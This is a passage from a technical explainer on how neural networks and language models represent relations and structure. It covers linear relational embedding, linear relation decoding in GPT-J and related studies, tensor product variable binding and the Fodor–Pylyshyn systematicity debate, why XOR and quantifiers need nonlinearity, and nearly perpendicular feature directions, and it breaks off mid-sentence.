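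Three dimensions were also enough for the 24 people in Hinton's family trees. The system learned all 112 facts, and when twelve were left out of training, it still answered those twelve correctly. It also named Colin's two aunts after training had omitted both facts about them, which required working out what "aunt" means and where Colin belongs in the tree. The vectors and matrices contain 24 × 3 + 12 × 9 = 180 numbers, compared with 6,912 entries in the twelve full tables. A few dimensions can therefore be enough to represent known facts and infer missing ones, at least in a domain as regular as kinship.

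Paccanaro and Hinton also used a real family of 49 people and 644 facts. In most of the generalisation errors in the family tasks, the system treated "brother of" as "son of the parents of", so a man could be his own brother. PPᵀ has the same flaw. Paccanaro and Hinton attribute the errors to the lack of any mechanism for variable binding, which here would mark that the two roles belong to different people.

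### Reading a matrix out of a language model

Linear relational embedding trains on triples and has a matrix for each relation by design, whereas a language model trains on text and its computation is nonlinear. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Evan Hernandez and colleagues tested whether the part of that computation that answers a question about a relation still behaves like multiplying by one matrix and adding a constant vector. In the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", let s be the hidden state at "Davis" in a middle layer, and let o be the final hidden state, from which the model predicts "trumpet". Let F be the function the model computes to get from s to o, so that o = F(s).

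Near a given point, a derivative approximates a curve by a straight line. For example, at x = 3, x² is 9 and its slope is 6, so near that point x² is roughly 6x − 9. The approximation is close at 3.1, where it gives 9.6 instead of 9.61, but worse at 5, where it gives 21 instead of 25. For a function from vectors to vectors, the slope is a matrix W, called the Jacobian, whose entries give the rate at which each output entry changes with each input entry. Near a subject s₀, F(s) is approximately Ws + b, where b = F(s₀) − Ws₀.

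Hernandez and colleagues calculated W and b at eight subjects for each relation, with the other seven facts in the prompt as examples, and averaged the results. The averaged matrix understated the effect of changing the subject, much as the slope of x² at 3, which is 6, understates its rise between 3 and 5, so they multiplied W by a constant, 2.25 for GPT-J. To test the map, they applied it to another subject's hidden state, scored every token with the model's output vectors, and compared the top token with the model's answer. The share of matches is the map's faithfulness. It averaged 59% over all relations with the constant at 2.25, 43% without scaling, and 17% when the subject had no influence.

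The 47 relations cover facts, common sense, grammar and social stereotypes, with about 11,000 subject–object pairs. Hernandez and colleagues tested the maps only on pairs that the model itself answered correctly, about half of them for GPT-J. The results vary widely, as this selection shows.

| Relation | Different answers in the data | Faithfulness | Success in changing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
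| Comparative of an adjective | 57 | 98% | 94% |
| Past tense of a verb | 76 | 95% | 97% |
| Capital of a country | 24 | 88% | 99% |
| Sport of a professional player | 5 | 76% | 94% |
| Currency of a country | 23 | 58% | 98% |
| Country of a landmark | 91 | 36% | 68% |
| Headquarters of a company | 163 | 21% | 49% |
| Father of a person | 968 | 7% | 28% |
| CEO of a company | 287 | 6% | 31% |

Faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of the relations. For company CEOs, none of the linear methods that Hernandez and colleagues tried exceeded 6% at any layer, although GPT-J named 69 CEOs correctly (an appendix gives an average of about 90). The model therefore retrieves this information in some way that a single matrix doesn't approximate. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that one layer may not be able to linearly encode a relation with so many possible answers. The relations with hundreds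 of answers do have low scores in the table. The grammatical relations are less of an exception than they seem, because the scoring compares only the first token, which an adjective and its comparative often share.

Adding the average difference o − s to the subject, as in the translation scheme, was less faithful than the matrix with its constant, and so was a linear regression trained on the same eight examples. The matrix method also worked poorly on the subject's initial embedding, before the early layers had processed it. The linear map therefore describes how the model reads a fact out of a hidden state, but not how the fact got there, which depends on how the weights store it.

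A map could also match the model's answers without resembling the computation that produces them. To check this, Hernandez and colleagues used W in reverse to change an answer. Cat Stevens plays the guitar, so his final hidden state o′ leads to "guitar". If the map is accurate, adding W⁻¹(o′ − o) to the hidden state for Miles Davis should replace "trumpet" with "guitar". They inverted only the strongest directions of W, because the weak ones mostly amplify noise. After the edit, GPT-J continued "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar live with his band". Such edits succeeded 81% of the time on average, and for nearly every relation the success rate was higher than the faithfulness. An edit is an easier test of the map than a prediction, since it only has to move the hidden state far enough in the right direction. Still, edits calculated from W would not succeed so often if W had nothing to do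 with how the model arrives at its answers.

The maps can recover facts that the model fails to output. Hernandez and colleagues wrote nearly 12,000 prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then began the same sentence again for GPT-J to complete. GPT-J ranked the true answer first in 2% of cases. The map for the relation, applied to the hidden state at "England", ranked it first in 54%. When the prompts included an instruction to repeat the falsehood exactly, the figures were 3% for GPT-J and 63% for the map.

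The family table P can be applied twice in a row because it takes a person to a person. Each map that Hernandez and colleagues extracted instead takes a subject's hidden state in a middle layer to a final hidden state that predicts a token, and nothing turns that output back into a subject. Multiplying the map for "mother" by itself therefore doesn't give "grandmother". They didn't test questions that take several steps.

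### Why some relations are more linear than others

*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) argues that linearity depends mostly on the subject's hidden state rather than on the relation itself. The researchers repeated the method on OLMo-3-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, for the 28 relations whose subjects have names. Faithfulness varied about as much as before, with 87.5% for capitals and 7.5% for a person's father. The figure for capitals is imprecise because the data contain only 24 countries. The researchers also chose the layer and scaling constant for each relation using the same subjects that they scored, which tends to raise the results.

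They then tried to predict these scores without using the relations. For a country such as France, they took the neutral prompt "France is known for" and calculated how the final hidden state responds to small changes in the country's hidden state, averaged over eight other countries. They applied the resulting matrix to the difference between France and those countries. This ranked all tokens by how strongly the model associates them with France in particular. They then looked up the rank of the model's answer to the actual question. A country's capital typically ranked about 7th, and a company's CEO about 32,000th. Across the 28 relations, the typical rank predicted faithfulness with a correlation of 0.74, where 1 would mean that both measures ordered the relations identically.

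On this account, a linear map works when the answer is already prominent in the subject's hidden state. This is true of Paris when the subject is France, but not of a politician's father when the subject is the politician. Having few possible answers also helps. For the continent of a landmark, faithfulness was 92% although the right continent was not especially prominent, because there were only five possible answers.

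The correlation was lower in six other models, between 0.43 and 0.69. It also depended on the wording of the neutral prompt, ranging from 0.24 to 0.73 for Qwen3 8B. In that model, scoring the subject's hidden state directly with the output vectors gave a higher correlation of 0.79. This cruder readout doesn't use the relation either, so the result casts doubt on the particular method but not on the main claim.

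Prominence in the hidden state may reflect the training text. According to Rohweder and colleagues, *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reported that the maps are more faithful when subjects and objects often occur together in that text. The training text of OLMo-3-7B is public, so Rohweder and colleagues counted documents themselves. The number of documents that mention both subject and object had a correlation of 0.46 with faithfulness. The count for the object alone had a correlation of 0.57, and the count for the subject alone had almost no predictive value. They call these associations exploratory, partly because many of the relations share subjects and objects.

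The maps' errors are also what one would expect if the maps mainly pick up strong associations. In one test with 22 countries, the map for "capital" was right for seven of the nine in the original data, but for only five of the thirteen that were added, which are rarer in text. The model itself gave all 22 capitals correctly. The map gave Paris as the capital of both Ivory Coast and Morocco, and Geneva as the capital of Switzerland. These wrong answers are well-known cities with a connection to the country.

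Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, tested linearity with a different probe. They took thousands of sentences and recorded a model's answers to a question about each. The questions were about the sentence's tense, its language, whether it states a fact or an opinion, and whether it is true. They trained a linear classifier to reproduce the probabilities of those answers from the model's hidden state for the sentence without the question. On sentences the probe hadn't seen, its agreement with the model was at least 0.90 out of 1 for tense and truth in both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. For language, it was 0.98 in Llama but 0.62 in Gemma. For fact versus opinion, it was 0.88 in Llama and no better than chance in Gemma.

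On the same data, the derivative method came close to these results only for truth. Valer and colleagues conclude that it misses linear structure that exists. However, they trained their probe on thousands of examples, and it could have found information that the model doesn't use when it answers. The derivative method uses a few examples and starts from the model's own computation, so its success is stronger evidence about how the model works, while its failure is weaker evidence about what the hidden state contains. These results also don't carry over directly to capitals and CEOs, because tense and truth are properties of a sentence and have two or three possible values.

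### Relation or shared property?

In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Miranda Christ and colleagues studied the 47 relations together instead of one by one. A matrix for GPT-J has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, so 47 of them contain about 788 million numbers. Christ and colleagues trained a much smaller system to do the same job. It reduces the embedding of the relation's name to a few numbers r₁, r₂ and so on, and uses them to mix a few matrices that all relations share:

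R = r₁M₁ + r₂M₂ + …

The shared matrices are also small, because the system reduces the subject's vector to a short list of numbers and expands the result at the end. With 50 numbers for the subject, 8 for the relation and 50 for the output, the whole system uses about 462,000 numbers. Systems with fewer than a million numbers gave more correct answers than the separate maps did.

Christ and colleagues trained the smaller system from scratch on the true answers rather than compressing the maps from the derivative method, which used eight examples per relation. Its million numbers for about 11,000 facts come to some 90 per fact, which leaves room for memorising. But two results count against pure memorisation. When the researchers replaced the subjects' and objects' vectors with random ones, small systems could not even learn the facts they trained on. And with a quarter of the facts held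 out, the system matched or beat always guessing the most common answer in 34 of the 47 relations. On a larger set of 79 relations, it got 42% of the held-out facts right, compared with 30% for that guess.

All four studies of language models measure how well a linear map agrees with some right answer, but they define agreement differently.

| Study | Source of the map | What counts as right |
|---|---|---|
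| Hernandez and colleagues | Derivatives at eight subjects | The model's answer, on facts that it gets right |
| Rohweder and colleagues | Derivatives at eight subjects | The model's answer, even if it is false |
| Valer and colleagues | Training on the model's answers | The model's answer, with the true one scored separately |
| Christ and colleagues | Training on the true answers | The true answer |

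The definition of faithfulness can change the scores considerably. When Christ and colleagues repeated the derivative method on GPT-J, faithfulness averaged 41%, compared with the 59% that Hernandez and colleagues reported. Part of the gap probably comes from facts that GPT-J itself gets wrong, which one definition counts as errors and the other excludes.

To find out why so few numbers suffice, Christ and colleagues applied the map for each relation to the subjects of every other relation. Many maps were interchangeable. The maps for the typical gender of an occupation, a university degree and a character trait each scored about 65% on any of the three relations, and the occupation map did better on character traits than the map made for them. The maps that return a country also worked on one another's subjects, whether those were cities, landmarks or people's names. They conclude that the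 maps mostly extract a broad property, such as "country of X", rather than a specific relation, such as "capital of".

Some of the overlaps had little to do with meaning. The map for the first letter of a word also worked for superlatives, probably because "fastest" begins with the same token as "fast". Another group of maps only copied part of the subject, such as the mathematician's name from the name of a theorem. The groups also did not always match human categories. The maps for several relations about age did not work for one another, although Christ and colleagues had expected these relations to share a map.

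The overlaps are most common in the set of 79 relations, which Christ and colleagues assembled so that many would share a property. In the original 47, most maps worked best on their own relation and poorly on others. The property-based reading is therefore well supported for relations whose answers are of the same kind, but the results don't show that all relations overlap.

Whether a map for "country of X" carries the relation "is the capital of" depends on the task. The map can return the right country for every capital, so it can complete triples such as (Paris, capital of, ?). But it also takes Lyon to France, so it can't be used to tell true triples from false ones such as (Lyon, capital of, France). Measures of faithfulness don't detect this because they only test the map on subjects for which the question makes sense, which here are capitals. The map still represents a relation between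 things and countries, but a less precise one than "is the capital of".

A harder case is two relations with the same subjects and the same kind of answer. For the 22 countries mentioned above, whose capitals aren't their largest cities, Rohweder and colleagues split the maps for "capital" and "largest city" into a matrix and a constant vector each, then exchanged the parts. The "capital" map gave the right answer for 12 countries, both with its own matrix and with the one for "largest city". The constant alone gave no correct answers. Putting the "capital" matrix into the "largest city" map reduced the number of correct answers from 12 to 8. Exchanging the matrices also made little difference for 24 athletes and the relations "sport" and "position". In these cases, the constant contains most of what distinguishes the two relations. The samples are small and come from one model, and the researchers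 could not run the test on "father" and "mother" because the original maps for those relations fail.

Suppose that for Australia the matrix gives Sydney a score of 5 and Canberra a score of 4, because both cities are prominent. The constant for "capital" adds 3 to every national capital, so Canberra outscores Sydney 7 to 5. The constant for "largest city" instead adds 3 to every city that is the largest in its country, so Sydney outscores Canberra 8 to 4. This works because being a capital is a property of Canberra, whichever country the question is about. This is the As + Br scheme again, so the output vectors cannot all be exact, but the right token can still score highest.

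Even by this looser standard, some pairs of relations cannot share a matrix. Suppose Ann loves tea and hates coffee, while Bob loves coffee and hates tea. Let d be tea's score minus coffee's score when the shared matrix is applied to Ann, and let the constants for "loves" and "hates" add l and h to that difference. Tea must score higher for "Ann loves", so d + l > 0, and coffee must score higher for "Ann hates", so d + h < 0. Therefore l must be greater than h. The same argument for Bob requires h to be greater than l, so no choice of constants works. Separate matrices for "loves" and "hates" solve the problem.

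Arithmetic gives an example of matrices that do depend on the relation. Christ and colleagues trained their system on some of 50 relations such as "plus 6" and "minus 3", then had it produce matrices for the others from their names alone. These matrices gave the right answer 96% of the time on average. Because "plus 6" takes 13 to 19 and "minus 3" takes it to 10, the system had to use the relation and could not rely on a fixed property of 13. With relations about the world, it succeeded only when a new relation was so close to one from training that their matrices were interchangeable. Christ and colleagues suggest that better results would require many more relations and a regular arrangement of their matrices. Arithmetic relations have such an arrangement, since "plus 6" lies between "plus 5" and "plus 7", but "CEO of" has no similar place between two other relations.

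## Keeping order, roles and conditions apart

A relation's matrix acts on one subject at a time, but a sentence combines several words, and its meaning depends on the role each word plays. Adding the vectors for "dog", "bites" and "man" gives the same total for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". Zuidema and Le, in *Vector-based and Neural Models of Semantics*, point out that multiplying the vectors entry by entry has the same flaw, because neither operation depends on the order of its inputs.

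### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that the mind can't be a neural network at the level that psychology describes. Connectionism models thought with networks of simple units that add up weighted inputs. The classical view they defended treats thought as operations on structured symbols, much as in a computer program. Both sides accepted that the mind represents the world, but they disagreed about whether its representations have parts that combine by rules, as the words of a sentence do.

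The argument starts from the claim that thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that the dog bites the man can also think that the man bites the dog. This is easy to explain if both thoughts consist of the same parts in different roles, since a person who has the parts and can combine them can form either thought. If each thought were a single unit without parts, a person might be able to form one but not the other.

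Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could be wired to run a symbol system, but they argued that the symbol system would then be the theory of thought and the network would describe only the hardware. *Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994), which disputes the argument, presents it as a dilemma. If a network's representations have no structure, the network only makes associations and can't account for much of cognition. If they do, the network merely implements cognitive processes and adds nothing to the theory of them.

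Chater and Oaksford replied in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (1990) that connectionists had never given up structured representations and had made many attempts to build them. The most general attempt responded directly to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

### Binding words to roles

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, gave each role a vector of its own, as well as each word. A word that occupies a role is the role's "filler". The method has three steps:

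1. Multiply every entry of the filler's vector by every entry of the role's vector. The resulting table is the tensor product of the two vectors, also called their outer product.
2. Add up the tables for all the fillers in the sentence.
3. To find out what fills a role, multiply the total by that role's vector.

Let dog be (2, 1) and man (1, 3), and let the role of biter be (1, 1) and the role of bitten (1, −1). The verb is the same in both sentences, so the example leaves it out. For "dog bites man", the table for dog as biter has rows (2, 2) and (1, 1), and the table for man as bitten has rows (1, −1) and (3, −3). The two sentences have these totals:

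| | dog bites man | man bites dog |
|---|---|---|
| First row | (3, 1) | (3, −1) |
| Second row | (4, −2) | (4, 2) |

The first column, (3, 4), is the sum dog + man, which loses the order. The second column is dog − man for the first sentence and man − dog for the second, so it records who bit whom.

To ask who did the biting in "dog bites man", multiply the total by (1, 1). Each row gives the sum of its entries, so the result is (4, 2), which is twice the vector for dog. Multiplying by (1, −1) gives (2, 6), twice the vector for man. For the other sentence the two answers change places. In general, if f₁ and f₂ are the fillers and r₁ and r₂ their roles, multiplying the total by r₁ gives

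f₁(r₁ · r₁) + f₂(r₂ · r₁).

The second term is zero when the roles are at right angles. Dividing by r₁ · r₁, which is 2 in the example, then recovers the filler exactly.

Each role's filler can be extracted separately as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, because a suitable set of "unbinding" vectors then exists. The roles don't have to be at right angles. For example, if the roles are (1, 0) and (1, 1), the vector (1, −1) has an inner product of 1 with the first and 0 with the second, so it extracts only the first role's filler. If role vectors have m entries, at most m roles can meet this condition. Beyond that limit, the extracted fillers start to contain traces of other fillers, and the errors grow gradually as the structure gets larger.

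Earlier networks mostly used a separate group of units for each role. NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English, took in seven letters at a time and had one group of units for each position. This is the special case of Smolensky's method in which the role vectors are one-hot. In general, his method lets every unit help represent every word and role. A bound structure can itself fill a role in a larger one, as "the dog bite the man" does in "Ann saw the dog bite the man".

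A system built this way is systematic in the sense Fodor and Pylyshyn required. The same multiplication can combine any filler with any role, so a system that can represent one of the two sentences can also represent the other.

### The cost in size

The drawback is the size of the tables. A filler with n entries and a role with m entries produce n × m products. Two vectors of 4,096 entries, the length of GPT-J's hidden states, produce about 16.8 million. Each further level of nesting multiplies the size again. *Should Semantic Vector Composition be Explicit?* (Widdows, Howell and Cohen, 2021) gives the example of a grammar-based system that represents a relative pronoun, such as "that" in "the cat that chased the mouse", by a table with four dimensions. With 300 entries along each dimension, the table has 8.1 billion entries, and storing this one word takes over 30 gigabytes.

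Tables of different shapes are also hard to compare. If a noun is a vector and an adjective is a matrix, a system has no direct way to measure how similar "Italy" and "Italian" are.

Several methods compress the table to the length of an ordinary vector. Circular convolution, which Tony Plate developed, adds up the table's entries along its diagonals, wrapping round at the edges. In two dimensions, it combines (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂) into

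(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, a₁b₂ + a₂b₁).

Suppose dog is (2, 1) again and the role is (1, 0.1). Combining them gives (2.1, 1.2). In two dimensions, combining this result with the role again approximately undoes the first step and gives (2.22, 1.41). This is much closer to dog than to man at (1, 3), so looking up the nearest known word gives dog. The noise grows with each pair added to the same vector, so the method needs vectors with many dimensions, in which accidental overlaps are relatively small.

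Circular convolution gives the same result in either order. This does no harm when a filler combines with a role, but it matters when two words combine directly, as in "wet fish". A common solution is to shuffle the entries of the second vector in a fixed way before combining the two.

Another method keeps the order without multiplying the inputs together. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) describes how two fixed matrices A and B can encode an ordered pair (x, y) as Ax + By. If A leaves vectors unchanged and B turns them by 90 degrees anticlockwise, "dog bites man" becomes (2, 1) + (−3, 1) = (−1, 2), while "man bites dog" becomes (1, 3) + (−1, 2) = (0, 5). Two numbers are too few to recover arbitrary pairs. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, random matrices send x and y in nearly perpendicular directions, so inner products can recover both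 with small errors if each contains only a few active features.

This method is closely related to Smolensky's. For a fixed role, each entry of the tensor product is a fixed multiple of an entry of the filler. If another fixed matrix then compresses the table of these entries to a vector, the result is the same as multiplying each filler by a matrix for its role and adding the products, A₁f₁ + A₂f₂ and so on. A network could therefore use compressed role bindings without ever computing a large table.

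### Words as matrices

Matrices can also replace word vectors altogether. *Compositional Matrix-Space Models of Language* (Rudolph and Giesbrecht, 2010) represents each word by a square matrix and a sentence by the product of its words' matrices. For example, the matrix for "dog" could have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the one for "man" (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the one for "bites" (2, 0) and (0, 1). Multiplying the matrices in sentence order gives rows (3, 1) and (1, 1) for "dog bites man", but (2, 2) and (2, 3) for "man bites dog".

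The scheme includes many others as special cases. The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (v, 1) stores the number v, and multiplying it by the matrix for w gives the matrix for v + w. Matrix products can therefore do everything that sums do. They can also simulate any finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads. Each word's matrix has a 1 wherever the word moves the machine from one state to another. With a suitable acceptance test, small matrices can also recognise palindromes of any length, which no finite automaton can do.

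But a product of matrices keeps the order of the words and loses their grouping, because (AB)C always equals A(BC). "Old men and women" has the same matrix whether or not the women are old. It is also generally impossible to recover the separate words from the product, whereas the tensor method is designed to allow this.

### How language models keep track of roles

A transformer avoids part of the problem because it keeps a separate hidden state for every token. "Dog" and "man" don't have to be combined in one vector until a later position uses information about both, such as the position where the model predicts the next word.

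Many accounts treat a single hidden state as a weighted sum of feature vectors. Wattenberg and Viégas call this a "bag of features" and point out that it omits how the features relate. Adding a duck feature and a capybara feature describes a scene with both animals, but the sum is the same whichever animal is sitting on the other. If a model distinguishes the roles by applying a different matrix for each, researchers searching for features will find two "duck" directions, one for each role. If they suppress only one, they may be surprised that the model still refers to ducks.

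Wattenberg and Viégas also review signs that models link separate tokens. In one proposed mechanism, items that belong together carry similar tags. In "Ann lives in Paris and Bob lives in Rome", the hidden states for Ann and Paris would share one tag, and those for Bob and Rome another. Like ID numbers in a database, the tags have no meaning of their own, so a search for meaningful directions could miss them. Other work found that distances between the hidden states of BERT, an early transformer, reflect the number of grammatical steps between words. These distances don't show who bites whom, because "dog" and "man" are each one step from "bites" in both "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". As of 2024, the evidence that models use tensor products was mixed. A test on CLIP, a model that links images and text, was largely negative, but some recurrent networks appeared to use something similar.

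Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, argue that compressed tensor products underlie much of what researchers have found in hidden states. They fitted the following formula to existing networks, with W a matrix that compresses the table and b a constant vector:

h = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b.

In the formula, ⊗ is the tensor product. The simplest networks Zhang and McCoy tested were recurrent ones that copied or reversed six-digit sequences, with positions as roles. When they replaced the network's hidden state with the formula's approximation, the network produced the right output 99.97% of the time. They then recorded the vectors that models produced for sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", using 77 occupations and five verbs. For three models designed to turn sentences into vectors, the formula explained over 90% of the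 variation in those vectors. For three language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters, it explained over 60% of the variation in the hidden state at the full stop.

The formula accounts for analogies between whole sequences. Changing the second digit of a sequence from 1 to 5 adds W((f₅ − f₁) ⊗ r₂) to its vector, whatever the other digits are, so the vectors for two pairs of sequences that differ in this way form a parallelogram. In the digit networks, adding and subtracting hidden states found the right sequence 99.2% of the time. This test allowed the items in the question as answers, which the standard word-analogy test does not. Probes and feature dictionaries derived from the fitted formula mostly performed about as well as ones trained in the usual way.

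Another experiment tested whether the structure affects the models' behaviour. The models had to complete "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the". Replacing a hidden state with the matching one from a sentence about a linguist can change the answer from "actor" to "linguist", depending on the layer and position. Zhang and McCoy instead calculated the replacement from the formula, using only the difference between "actor" and "linguist" in the subject role. Across layers and positions, the effects of the two methods had a correlation of at least 0.9998 in each of the three language models.

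These results support the claim that each word in a role makes its own additive contribution, but they are weaker evidence that a word uses the same filler vector in every role. The last experiment used 82 words, each with a 128-entry vector. That is enough room for the formula to give "actor as subject" and "actor as object" two unrelated vectors, and it would then fit as well as a plain list of word–role features. In a stronger test, which Zhang and McCoy describe as exploratory, the formula still worked for word–role pairs left out of training, for which a plain list would have no entry. The researchers also chose the roles by hand and used a single sentence pattern in which the subject is always the second word, so the fit alone can't show whether the formula is capturing grammatical role or position.

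### What is left of the dilemma

Smolensky's construction shows that vectors can have parts in roles. Whether such a network merely implements a symbol system is harder to settle. Smolensky argued that it does more, because it can process a bound structure all at once without following symbolic rules step by step. In the small example, for instance, multiplying the table for "dog bites man" on the right by the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, −1) changes the sign of its second column, which produces the table for "man bites dog". This single multiplication never extracts either word, whereas a symbolic program would typically read out both and write them back in the other order. A network that stores too many bindings also makes gradual errors, which a purely symbolic description doesn't predict.

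Fodor and Pylyshyn can still object that none of this guarantees that a network is systematic. They wanted to explain why the ability to think one thought always comes with the ability to think its counterpart. Even if a network uses tensor products, training could leave it able to represent dogs only as biters. Systematicity therefore has to be tested in each trained network, as Zhang and McCoy began to do by leaving out word–role pairs. If people or models turn out to be only partly systematic, the lack of a guarantee counts in favour of networks.

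### Why fixed matrices are not enough

Representing roles isn't enough for a network to act on conditions, such as reversing a judgement when "not" appears. "Bad" and "not good" are unfavourable, while "good" and "not bad" are favourable. Let x be 1 if the phrase contains "not" and 0 otherwise, and let y be 1 for "bad" and 0 for "good". The phrase is unfavourable when exactly one of x and y is 1, a condition logicians call "exclusive or".

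No formula of the form ax + by + c can compute the exclusive or (XOR) of x and y. When x and y are both 0, the answer must be 0, so c = 0. When only x is 1, the answer must be 1, so a = 1, and b = 1 for the same reason. When both are 1, the formula then gives 2 instead of 0.

Accepting any score above a cut-off t doesn't help. For any a, b and c, the scores for (1, 0) and (0, 1) add up to a + b + 2c, and so do the scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1). The first two scores must each be above t and the other two must not be, so the same sum would have to be both more than 2t and at most 2t. The case of Ann and Bob, who have opposite tastes in tea and coffee, failed for the same reason.

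More layers make no difference either. A stack of fixed matrices is equivalent to a single one, and any constants added along the way combine into a single constant. As Smolensky's fillers and roles show, though, multiplying inputs by each other provides new information. The formula

x + y − 2xy

gives 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four cases, as required. The tensor product of (1, x) and (1, y) contains the four numbers 1, x, y and xy, and the formula is just a weighted sum of these. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, offers another solution, since ReLU(x + y) − 2 ReLU(x + y − 1) gives the same four answers.

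### Where a transformer goes beyond fixed matrices

Transformers contain several steps that a fixed matrix can't reproduce.

| Step | What it does | Why no fixed matrix can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention score | Takes the inner product of a query and a key | Both come from the text |
| Softmax | Turns the scores into weights and multiplies vectors from other positions by them | The weights depend on the text |
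| Gating in feed-forward blocks | Multiplies one signal by another that controls how much of it passes | Both depend on the hidden state |
| Normalization | Divides a vector by a measure of its length | The divisor depends on the vector |

Swish is a common gate. It computes x · sigmoid(βx), where β is a constant and the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Swish leaves large positive values almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero.

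These steps are easy to overlook because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that this addition doesn't make the transformer linear in any useful sense. Suppose the stream is a single number x, and the next layer adds ReLU(x − 2) to it. If x is 1, the layer adds nothing and the result is 1. If a researcher first adds 3, x becomes 4, the layer adds 2, and the result is 6, so adding 3 changed the result by 5. Experiments show that adding vectors to hidden states often does have the intended effect on a model's output, but this doesn't follow from the transformer's design.

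*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) rewrites models with up to 14 billion parameters as one matrix per input token, for one given text at a time. Multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding the results reproduced the model's final vector with a relative error below 10⁻¹³. This seems to contradict the findings above, but the matrices depend on the text. The method writes each step as an input-dependent matrix multiplied by the input, then holds that matrix fixed at its current value. For example, x² is x times x. Fixing the first factor at 3 gives 3x, which correctly gives 9 at x = 3 but gives 12 instead of 16 at x = 4.

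The matrices therefore differ for every text, and Golden found that they fail even for inputs very close to the original. Hernandez and colleagues, by contrast, extracted maps that use one matrix per relation and were meant to work for many subjects.

Exact agreement at a single input also proves little, since some matrix can always achieve it. The more informative finding is that each matrix had only a few strong directions, many of which corresponded to relevant words. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", these words included "bridge" and "Marin" on the input side and "most" and "first" as possible continuations.

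### "Not", "some" and "every"

Logic has been the hardest part of language for semantic theories based on linear algebra. Grefenstette (2013), in *Towards a Formal Distributional Semantics*, showed that tensors can reproduce predicate logic without quantifiers. This logic covers statements about individuals and their relations, joined by "and", "or" and "not", but excludes words such as "some" and "every", which generalise over many things.

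In a construction of this kind, true is the vector (1, 0), false is (0, 1), and each individual has a one-hot vector. The relation "bites" is a three-dimensional table that maps a biter and the one bitten to true or false, so it can make "dog bites man" true and "man bites dog" false. "Not" is the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which swaps the two truth values. "And" maps truth values p and q to the vector (p₁q₁, p₁q₂ + p₂q₁ + p₂q₂), whose first entry is 1 only if both are true.

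Quantifiers are harder. According to *Category-Theoretic Quantitative Compositional Distributional Models of Natural Language Semantics* (2013), linear maps do not at first sight suffice for all the logical words, so the paper adds non-linear operations. For two dogs, let x and y be 1 if the respective dog barks and 0 if it doesn't. "Some dog barks" should have the value 1 if one or both of them bark, but x + y gives 2 when both do. The correct formula, x + y − xy, contains a product of the two inputs. The formula for three dogs needs a product of all three inputs, and the formula for ten needs a product of all ten, so no table with a fixed number of dimensions can handle groups of every size.

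A single ReLU step solves the problem for any number of dogs:

- "Some dog barks" is 1 − ReLU(1 − the number of barking dogs).
- "Every dog barks" is ReLU(1 − the number of silent dogs).

The second formula gives 1 if no dog is silent and 0 otherwise. The counts are inner products. If each vector has one entry per animal, the number of barking dogs is the inner product of a vector that marks the dogs and a vector that marks the animals that bark.

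Negation is simple for truth values but not for the meanings of words. One approach, which dates from 2003 and which Widdows and colleagues include in their survey, computes "a not b" by removing from a whatever points in the direction of b:

a − ((a · b) / (b · b)) b.

Suppose the first entry of a vector stands for finance and the second for rivers, so that "bank" is (3, 2) and "river" is (0, 1). Removing the part of "bank" that lies along "river" gives (3, 0) for "bank not river", which is useful in a search engine. This method can't give a meaning to "not bad", because there is no other word to remove "bad" from, and removing it from itself leaves the zero vector.

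Double negation is another test. Swapping true and false twice restores the original value, and removing a direction twice has the same effect as removing it once. Neither matches ordinary English, as the title of *"Not not bad" is not "bad"* (2013) illustrates. The paper also points out that Grefenstette defined the logical operators by hand rather than learning them, and did not claim that they extend to the high-dimensional vectors that represent words.

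## Facts stored in weight matrices

A hidden state in GPT-J has 4,096 entries, so at most 4,096 directions can all be at right angles to one another. GPT-J's training text mentions far more people, places and ideas than that. Many more directions can fit if they only have to be nearly at right angles, and such directions are good enough for storing facts.

### Nearly perpendicular directions

Suppose a coin toss decides each entry of a vector, with 1 for heads and −1 for tails. The cosine of two such vectors is the number of entries that match minus the number that differ, all divided by the total number of entries. With three entries, the number that match can't equal the number that differ, so the cosine is at least 1/3 in absolute value. With 1,000 entries, about 500 match and 500 differ, so the cosine is close to zero.

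| | 3 dimensions | 1,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Typical size of the cosine | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| Chance that it lies between −0.1 and 0.1 | 0% | 99.8% |
| Directions that can all be exactly at right angles | 3 | 1,000 |
| Directions that can all have cosines below 0.2 in size | 3 | at least 20,000 |

The last figure follows from a standard bound that Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) use in a proof in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. If the vectors have d entries, the chance that a given pair has a cosine of size μ or more is at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). For d = 1,000 and μ = 0.2, this is about 4 in a billion. A set of 20,000 vectors contains about 200 million pairs, so the expected number of pairs that overlap this much is below one, and some set of that size must have none. The possible number of vectors grows exponentially with d. For d = 4,096, the same calculation gives about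 6 × 10¹⁷.

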